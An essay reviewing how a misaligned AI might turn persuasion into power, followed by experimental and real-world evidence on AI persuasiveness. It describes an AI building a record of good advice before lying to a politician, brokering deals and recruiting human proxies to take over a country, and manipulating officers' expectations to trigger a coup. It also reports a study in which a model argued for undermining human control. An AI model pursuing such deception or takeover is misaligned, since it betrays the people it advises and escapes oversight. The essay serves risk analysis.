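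*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI in government, argues that an AI may have been giving excellent advice for months before it lies about something important, so its user will have good reasons to believe it. The essay therefore rejects the common picture of a persuasive AI as a kind of salesman.

The essay imagines a busy politician whose AI falsely claims that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. The politician once ignored the AI over an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Other evidence also seems to support the AI's claim. A colleague has noticed that the adviser is often absent, a think tank has criticised the adviser's record, and constituents are writing in. Much of this material comes from the same AI, directly or indirectly. When the politician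 asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives a weak one. To the politician, the lie looks no different from the AI's earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true.

The politician's trust is reasonable but unsafe. Suppose the AI has given advice 500 times and been right every time. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next piece of advice is right as (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of successes so far. Here that is 501/502, or 99.8%. But the rule assumes that errors come at random. An adviser waiting for the best moment to lie would have the same record until that moment, so the record is very weak evidence of loyalty, even though it is strong evidence of ability.

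Rulers have always had advisers with their own agendas, and most governments survived them, partly because the advisers competed with one another and exposed one another's lies. Suppose six independent sources each have a 20% chance of repeating a certain falsehood. The chance that all six repeat it is 0.2⁶, or about one in 16,000, so a politician who hears the same claim from all six can be fairly confident that it is true. If all six instead rely on one AI that has a 20% chance of repeating the falsehood, the chance that they all repeat it is still 20%. The danger is greatest where one system advises the politician, the staff and the people who write to them, and where the subject has become too complicated for anyone to judge without its help.

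A second, competing AI might expose the lie. According to the essay, this probably would not work reliably, because the second AI might not see the relevant evidence, might collude with the first, or might confuse a politician who cannot tell which AI is right. Officials who respond by distrusting all AI advice would work more slowly than those who accept it and could lose out to them.

The essay predicts that a powerful AI could persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", such as that a loyal colleague is a traitor, but not that 1 + 1 = 3. That limit matters because an AI that gets an aide dismissed has removed one person from the discussion but has not gained control of a budget or an army. To gain command, it would need officials to transfer powers to it, and lawyers, colleagues and courts would have more reason to check such a proposal than ordinary advice. An AI could instead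 rely on people's habit of following its advice, without asking for formal powers, like the adviser in Sotala's example that comes to run a corporation. This control would last only as long as people chose to follow the advice, and they could stop as soon as they discovered a serious lie.

### Deals that benefit both sides

An AI might not have to lie to persuade people. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence. The AI can benefit from such an action too, without manipulating anyone. Binder treats this honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, since deception could only add to it.

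Binder compares the most powerful persuaders to market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares at any time. These firms spare buyers and sellers the trouble of finding each other and keep a small part of every sale, though they produce nothing tangible. A persuader at the centre of a network can do the same with favours. This helps because two parties can usually find only a few useful deals between themselves. Even if the persuader has nothing that one person wants, someone else in the network may have it and may want something that person can offer.

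Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The party's leader there had almost no formal authority, and the previous two leaders had lost their seats. Senators got their places on committees largely by seniority, so many sat on committees they did not much want. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to exchange them. He also learned who needed campaign money, who needed a bill to pass and who only needed to be seen voting a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they knew he had got them what they wanted and might not do so again if they crossed him.

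An AI could do this on a far larger scale. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. The 96 senators of Johnson's early years as leader formed 4,560 pairs, which one very energetic man could more or less keep in his head. A million people would form about 500 billion. Most pairs would have nothing worth trading, but an AI that knew what all those people wanted could search for pairs that did. Each successful deal would give more people a reason to tell the AI what they needed.

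People might accept such deals even if they did not want the AI to become powerful. Suppose a million people each take a deal worth $1,000 to them, and each deal adds one in ten million to the chance of a takeover, which each person regards as a personal loss of $5 million. Each person's own deal then costs them 50 cents in added risk, so accepting is an easy choice. Together, the deals create a 10% chance of takeover, which costs each person $500,000. Refusing alone would not help, because everyone else's deals would still go ahead. Binder concludes that persuasion can be "both rational and dangerous".

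Competition might keep any one AI from gaining too much. Rival AIs would offer better terms, just as rival market makers accept smaller margins, and people might have their own AIs to compare the offers. Binder is not confident this would last, because an AI that finds slightly better deals can use its gains to find even better ones.

A law could also solve the problem, because it can bind everyone at once. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a trading AI that acquired a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close its electronic stock markets before tolerating such dominance, and that anyone who wanted shares would have to sign for them in person. This may be too optimistic about how quickly governments act, but deals alone would not protect an AI from such measures. People who have had favours from an AI owe it favours in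 return, but they don't owe it obedience, and its earnings are safe only while courts and banks recognise them. Johnson's power also came with his office. When he became vice president in 1961, he tried to go on presiding over the Senate Democrats' meetings, but his former colleagues strongly resisted and he soon had little influence over them. An AI that grew rich through deals would have to use its wealth to gain political protection before enough people noticed how much it had.

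### People who hold power for an AI

A human proxy might knowingly act for an AI or think of it as an unusually good assistant. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes that an AI could help such a person take over a nation. It argues that willing people would be easy to find, since some users have already acted against their own interests under a chatbot's influence.

The essay's idea of backing many candidates rests on a simple formula. If each proxy has a probability p of reaching a position of real power, and the AI backs n of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

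P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI has 200 proxies and each independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, without any improvement in the AI's skill.

The formula is correct only if the attempts are independent, and attempts to gain power usually aren't. Hitler's party needed the Depression, and a hundred similar parties would have needed it too. Suppose outsiders can succeed only in a severe crisis, the chance of a crisis is 10%, and each proxy has a 10% chance of succeeding if one occurs. Each proxy's overall chance is still 1%. But in the 90% of cases without a crisis, all 200 fail, so the chance that any succeeds is only about 10%. Backing 2,000 proxies could not raise it above 10%. The proxies would also all have the AI as their adviser, so if it misjudged what voters or soldiers would accept, the mistake would affect all of them.

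The AI could reduce the risk of exposure, but not remove it, by backing proxies one at a time and stopping when one succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and a probability q of ending the whole scheme, the AI's overall chance of success can't exceed p/(p + q), however many proxies it tries.

| Assumptions about 200 proxies, each with a 1% chance | Chance that at least one succeeds |
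|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no exposure | 87% |
| Each attempt has a 1% chance of exposing the scheme | 49% |
| Each attempt has a 3% chance of exposing the scheme | 25% |
| No exposure, but success requires a crisis that has a 10% chance of occurring | 10% |

The method depends on failed proxies keeping quiet, which is a lot to ask of ambitious people who have just lost.

Proxies who already hold high office would help an AI far more than 200 outsiders would. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people using obedient AI ends up controlling humanity's future. Most of that chance involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it. These estimates are largely guesses,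 and they assume that AI does what its controllers intend. A company leader acting for an AI would face much the same obstacle from the government.

If a proxy does reach the top, the AI has to keep control of someone who commands soldiers and needs its help less than before. It would be in Papen's position after Hitler became chancellor. The plan looks most likely to fail at this point, unless the proxy then replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) points out that an AI takeover and a coup by a small group using AI would follow almost the same steps. In both, superhuman AI seizes power, and the only difference is whether it does so for itself or for the group. A leader who relied on AI systems to seize a country might not find out which had happened until the systems refused an order.

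### Personal relationships with millions of people

An AI that people already talk to every evening has their attention, so it avoids the limit Tadepalli describes in a subtitle, that AIs can win a debate but "can't make you listen". Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, expected AI systems to become more persuasive as they became more human-like and formed ongoing relationships with users. An AI can remember the worries and hopes of everyone who uses it, while a politician can know only a few hundred people well.

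An AI could gain many helpers even if very few of its users became devoted to it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* estimates that the leading chatbots reach almost a billion people. If one in 100,000 of them would do a serious favour for an AI they loved or admired, that would be about 10,000 people. The essay compares this with founding a religion and suggests that "a god that actually responds to prayers" would attract followers more easily than traditional gods do. It also acknowledges that religions win few adult converts and have mostly grown through births, conquest or adoption by rulers, which suggests that conversation alone is a slow way to build a following.

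One reader of the essay described a more modest scenario, in which several talented people become attached to a likeable AI that is not necessarily very clever. They would do difficult things together for its sake, perhaps on their own initiative. The AI would contribute by bringing together people who would not normally cooperate. The reader thought that five slightly above-average people with different skills, who trusted one another through the same AI, would be formidable. However, the engineers and security experts who would be most useful seemed to the reader unusually resistant to falling for a chatbot, an impression based on people seen online rather than a survey.

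Another reader doubted that words would be enough, because cult leaders such as Charles Manson worked on their followers in person, with drugs and power games. The same sentence may have a different effect when a large, frightening man says it than when it appears on a screen. A third reader replied that an AI could also recruit a charismatic person to do the talking. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) counts building relationships as part of persuasion and, on this broad measure, rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional.

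Affection is also hard to turn into coordinated action. Someone would have to tell ten thousand devoted users in a hundred countries what to do, without any of them telling a journalist. The AI also depends on a service owned by a company to reach them. When OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Those users influenced the company's decision without anyone having to organise them. But OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and the users who objected could not prevent it. Once its owner had cut the connection, an AI with millions of friends would have little ability to direct them, unless some of them had already helped it to run elsewhere.

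### What people think others will do

People often decide what to do by guessing what others will do. An AI might therefore gain more by changing those guesses than by changing people's opinions. Linch gives the example of convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup, which becomes true if enough generals believe it.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) illustrates how sensitive such situations can be by imagining 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

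Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person breaks a window as before, but nobody is willing to be the only other rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd that is rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then:

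r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, which can happen at 1% or at 100% depending on a single person.

Granovetter's rioters can see what the others are doing. If they had to rely on reports, a lie that briefly deceived one person could restart the riot in the second crowd. Suppose one of the two people with threshold 2 hears that two people are already rioting, when only one is. That person joins, which makes the report true. The other person with threshold 2 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 3, and the riot spreads to all 100.

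Coups have much the same structure. Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* models people who will each revolt only if the total number who revolt reaches their own threshold. For example, three officers who will each act only if all three do could all act or all stay at home, depending on what they expect of one another, without any change in their opinion of the government. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews about coups in Ghana, that most officers in a coup want above all to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain, which is why they often rush to the radio station. An AI that wrote a country's news and carried its army's messages would be better able to shape officers' expectations than plotters with a radio station, because it could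 tell each officer something different.

But small errors would matter just as much to an AI as small pushes. To know which person to deceive, it would have to know everyone's threshold, and people may not know their own until the day comes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, also found that the model exaggerates how fragile these cascades are. They let people act slightly at random, so that each person joins with a probability of:

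p = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already taking part, and m sets how closely people stick to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, one of the paper's values, someone who is one rioter short of their threshold still joins 45% of the time. The second crowd has two such people, so there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them joins at the next step without a liar's help. Most of the unpredictability disappears, and the outcome depends more on how much the group wants to act.

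This makes it easier to predict what a crowd will do, but harder to make the crowd do something it does not want. An AI could probably speed up a coup that most officers already favoured, but would have much more trouble causing one that most opposed. The effect is strongest in large groups, so a decision made by a dozen generals could still depend on what one of them believes.

It is less clear whether AI can shift expectations across a whole population. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still an open question whether they change public opinion. A coup does not require a change in public opinion if the soldiers have already decided to support it. However, Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks that seizing military power would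 be much harder than many people in AI safety suggest.

Of the ways to turn persuasion into power, changing what soldiers expect of each other comes closest to giving an AI command, because soldiers obey an order largely when they expect other soldiers to obey it. It is also the easiest to undo. The leaders of the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev controlled Soviet television, yet the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank, and many soldiers did not want to fire on the people around him. False expectations have to last until enough people have acted on them, and officers who suspect that messages are forged can phone or visit one another. Until soldiers are willing to take orders from a machine, an AI would also need a human proxy for them to rally to, and that proxy would have just seen how quickly an army can change sides.

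## How persuasive are AI systems in experiments?

All of these routes to power require an AI to change what people believe or do. Researchers measure how well AI systems can do this by asking people for their opinions, having them chat with an AI and then asking again. Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI and human communicators influenced attitudes and behaviour about equally. Tadepalli cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven newer studies that also found them roughly equal. Since then, AI has become more persuasive than humans, at least in typed conversation.

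### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then paired the participant at random with an AI or a human persuader, without revealing which. The two exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

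Participants were assigned at random, so the groups should have been alike on average beforehand, and any later difference should be due to the persuaders. If the control group's average rating ended at 50 and another group's at 58, that group's persuaders had an effect of 8 percentage points. The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had an average effect of about 13 points. Every group of human persuaders had a smaller effect.

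| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

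The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters had also picked the proposals they expected to argue for most persuasively. Every group except the ordinary people competed for a top prize of £1,000. Even so, the best individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, which was below the AI's average.

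For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect grew by only about one point, which could have been chance. Compared with the AI's results in the same experiment, its lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

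Making the AI write shorter messages more slowly did much more to close the gap. A debater's typical message had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This makes the result less mysterious than "superhuman persuasion" suggests, but the advantage is real, because an AI doesn't have to type slowly outside an experiment. The advantage might be smaller in speech, because someone talking at 150 words a minute says about 240 words in 95 seconds, and an AI would have to speak slowly enough for people to follow. The human persuaders also weren't allowed to paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. Outside the experiment, a campaigner with a good file of arguments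 could close some of the gap.

The fourth experiment used real money. After a conversation with an AI or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more. This made the AI about three times as effective, although the canvassers' figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Because the sums were tiny and the money had just come from the researchers, the result is weak evidence about whether people would hand over their savings or passwords.

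### Why more claims persuade

In the debater study, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, called information density, accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Information density was also the main explanation in an earlier, larger study, published in *Science* in December 2025.

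*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers varied the size of the models, their instructions, the information about each user, and the post-training, which is further training, done after a model has learned from a huge body of text, to shape how it behaves.

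| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A second model chooses the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

To get the second result, the researchers trained a model on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds most. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the predicting model picked one. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method helped the leading commercial models less, adding about 0.6 points on average.

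The low figure for personal information is surprising, since many people fear that an AI will use such information to persuade them. The figure suggests that most people respond to much the same arguments. But the models had only a participant's opinions, reasons and basic details such as age and party. Years of someone's private messages would give an AI far more information, including what that person was ashamed of or afraid to lose.

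Anything that led the models to make more claims also tended to make those claims less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage combined would move people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

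The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model pressed for more facts runs out of accurate ones.

In the debater study, participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted the AI more after it had promoted a conspiracy than after it had debunked one. Instructions to say only accurate things made the AI much worse at promoting conspiracies,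 and later corrections reversed the damage. A misaligned AI would avoid following such instructions if it could, so the corrections matter more here, but they require someone else to know what the AI said.

Information density may not be the whole explanation. The slowed-down AI differed from the fast one in length and speed as well as in the number of claims. People may also treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one, or may not have time to object. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which everyone talked to an AI but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. In the debater study, nobody knew whether their partner was a person or an AI, so the AI might have done slightly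 better if it had said it was one.

### Votes, petitions and purchases

In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues had AI systems talk with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A brief chat moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. This happened even in the contest between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, although people might hold on to their choice of president more firmly than to an opinion on a minor policy. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the one in *Science*, attributes the effect to the many factual claims the models made, not to skill at psychological manipulation. Participants knew that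 the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might not carry over to a real campaign.

Tadepalli describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements, but the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments on other people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the two more directly, testing seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, a chat with an AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. These points count people who came to support the policy, so they are not comparable with movements on a 0–100 rating. On the minimum wage, the AI's effect was also larger, at 13.6 points compared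 with 5.9 for the video, but the video figure is an adjusted one from an older study because a fault had left the video blank.

The AI had more time than the videos did. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chat ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the AI. But a campaign can show a video to millions of people who would never agree to a chat. Chen and colleagues also found an exception to the rule about facts. Instructions to use information cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, though they slightly increased the effect of the other three models in that experiment.

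An AI seeking power would need people to act as well as agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to another website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

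In the first experiment, there was almost no relationship between how much the AI changed people's opinions and how many more signatures it produced, with a correlation of only 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, the researchers compared eight strategies. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

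This matters for takeover because an AI may not need to change people's views. A few people who already sympathise with its aims and only need a push to act might be more useful to it than thousands who have shifted slightly in its favour. However, signing a petition is a very small step, and nobody has shown that the same methods can get people to do anything risky.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied whether an AI could steer people's choices without their knowledge. They secretly designated a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book. When a search engine listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When the researchers told an AI assistant to promote those books, 61.2% did. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning,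 55.5% still did, a drop that could have been due to chance. When the researchers told the assistant to hide what it was doing, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and only about 15% noticed any bias.

The result is a reason to worry about advisers who shape decisions by choosing which options to mention. But participants had little reason to resist, since they knew almost nothing about the books and cared so little that most swapped their choice for a dollar. An official choosing among unfamiliar consultants might be just as easy to steer, but would be harder to steer on a question such as who commands the police, because they would already have an opinion and colleagues who disagreed.

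In all of these experiments, the AI tried to persuade because someone had told it to. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would do so without being told. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a series of claims and a simulated user who doubted them. One category of claims was about undermining human control, such as the claim that society should disregard legal constraints on AI. The model argued for claims in this category 25% of the time. After further training on harmless, truthful persuasive arguments, it did so 33% of the time, and the rate at which it tried to promote conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%. Training it on the answers of an "evil" character raised the rate for undermining human control to 59%. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, without retraining it, had no reliable effect.

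So developers could unintentionally make a model more inclined to persuade. But Chang and colleagues counted attempts at persuasion rather than successes, and the users were simulated, so the result does not show how persuasive such a model would be.

### Willing listeners, one conversation

In most of these experiments, researchers paid participants to discuss a subject they had not chosen. Participants usually had one conversation and answered the final questions immediately afterwards. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. On donations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after four and a half months. An AI that relied on a single conversation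 would have to act before the effect faded.

An AI could also try to persuade someone over many conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it regularly. After people had four weeks to get used to it, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this in passing, at most once per session and only when it fit the conversation. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one open debate about basic income with an AI.

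Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much opinions vary between people). The single open debate moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a proposed payment of $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point with stealth persuasion and 21 with the debate. The main difficulty was bringing up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40% of the users in the stealth group never saw it mentioned.

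Rare openings for a mention can't explain the whole difference. If the entire effect came from the 60% of users who saw one, it would average 0.034/0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, among them. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open debate. A passing remark is apparently much less persuasive than an argument, even when it comes from a familiar assistant and the user sees it more than once.

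This is reassuring about a chatbot that tries to influence the public without anyone noticing. It is less reassuring about an AI that advises a government. An official who asks for advice on a bill has already raised the subject and wants to hear arguments, so the AI would not have to wait for an opening or keep its remarks short.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how such an official's trust would develop. People answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI, which argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong only 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48%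 of the time, and a good record made no clear difference. People mostly started out trusting the AI and stopped only when they saw evidence against it.

In a further experiment with feedback, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The questions were mostly puzzles about physics and probability, on which people did no better than guessing, so deferring to an AI was often sensible. But people may not learn for years, if ever, whether advice on strategy or economic policy was right, and people in the experiment failed to notice a bad adviser when they lacked such feedback. People can still resist persuasion in some settings, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

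Nearly all this evidence is about text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes a group of 24 people who spoke with an AI and heard its replies, and the AI changed their opinions too. But they could also read a transcript, and the group was too small to show whether speech makes an AI more or less persuasive. No experiment has compared an AI with an experienced politician speaking in person, or with a friend the listener has trusted for 20 years. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that politicians, negotiators and salespeople might be more persuasive than the people they tested.

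Ethics rules also limit these experiments. Researchers can't let an AI blackmail participants, cut them off from their friends or talk them into a crime, and they normally have to explain any deception afterwards. The results may therefore understate how persuasive an AI could be if it used such methods. But the experiments also can't show that these methods would work on the people who matter for a takeover, who usually have some experience of dealing with liars.

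### What a lead of five points is worth

A lead of 5 points means that people's average rating is, for example, 63 after talking to an AI and 58 after talking to a skilled human. Everyone might have moved a little further, or a few people might have changed their minds completely. A small change in ratings can also move many people from opposing something to supporting it. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open debate changed average agreement by about 12% of the scale but changed support for the $1,500 payment by 21 points.

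Suppose for simplicity that one rating point is worth one percentage point of vote share. An AI that talked to a tenth of the voters just before an election would gain its side half a percentage point more than skilled human campaigners would by talking to the same people. That would change the result of a very close election, but not of most elections. If the conversations took place ten months earlier, the AI's lead over the human campaigners would have shrunk to about 1.5 rating points by the election, and the extra gain to 0.15 percentage points.

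The number of conversations an AI can hold could matter more than any lead it has over people in persuasiveness. A tenth of the voters in a US presidential election is about 15 million people. For human canvassers, talking to each of them for 14 minutes would take 3.5 million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 1,750 people. Copies of an AI could hold all those conversations in a day, if that many voters were willing to talk. Winning an election this way would only put a human candidate in office, and the AI would still face the difficulties of controlling a proxy.

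A modest advantage in persuasion could matter more when the audience is a small group with real authority. Among participants in the debater study who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 34% for the most successful group of humans. If five officials all opposed a measure and each decided independently, a persuader with a 34% chance of winning over each one would get a majority in 22% of cases. With a 48% chance, that rises to 46%.

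But those success rates come from policy questions on which the participants had nothing to lose. If the measure would hand control of the army to an AI, a skilled human might have a 1% chance of persuading each official, and an AI that was twice as persuasive would have a 2% chance. The AI's chance of winning over three of the five would be about one in 13,000, roughly eight times the human's. To have a realistic chance, it would need officials who were already close to agreeing, or a way to reach the same result through a series of smaller requests that each looked harmless.

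## Do AI systems sway people outside experiments?

Political campaigns and intelligence agencies can already use AI systems that beat champion debaters in typed conversation. Tadepalli argues that if this ability carried over to ordinary life, we should see its effects in elections and on social media, and that so far we don't. The opposing evidence comes from a secret test on Reddit, people who became attached to chatbots or developed delusions while using them, and deceptions aimed at individuals.

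### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli's main example is the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 elections. That implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000.

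The $187 million comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. The group had found 33 AI-generated ads by May. By early September, its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) listed at least 164, with spending of just under $80 million. Spending had reached $137 million by mid-October, according to the group's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and $187 million two weeks later. All these figures are undercounts, because the researchers find the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and visual signs of AI, and so miss ads that have none of these.

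In another way, the total overstates what AI did, because it measures the money spent promoting the ads and includes ads that campaigns only enhanced with AI. People still decided what most of these ads would argue and who would see them. The midterms therefore tested whether AI-made pictures and voices help human persuaders, not whether an AI can change someone's mind in conversation.

About 90% of the AI-generated ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who lost heavily. Republican strategists said afterwards that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). But a party can lose for many reasons, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads.

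Tadepalli has a better argument, based on the polls. If AI messages had won voters over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four percentage points in key races. This makes a large late effect unlikely, though a four-point polling error could easily hide a half-point gain. Many of the ads had also been running for months, so the polls would already have reflected any effect they had by then.

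FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates, based on one mayoral campaign, that some of the ads were meant to spread among online influencers who already like the candidate, rather than to persuade undecided voters. That could bring in donations and followers without winning many votes in the city.

Jackson and Harper (2025) similarly conclude in *Promise and Peril* that generative AI did not affect the outcome of the 2024 US elections. They describe a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged people not to vote in a primary, and Russian attempts to interfere using AI.

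### Chatbots that text voters

A few campaigns let AI systems talk to voters directly, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns give these chatbots approved material and instructions on how to talk to voters, and each chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some try to change people's minds, while others mainly record what voters care about.

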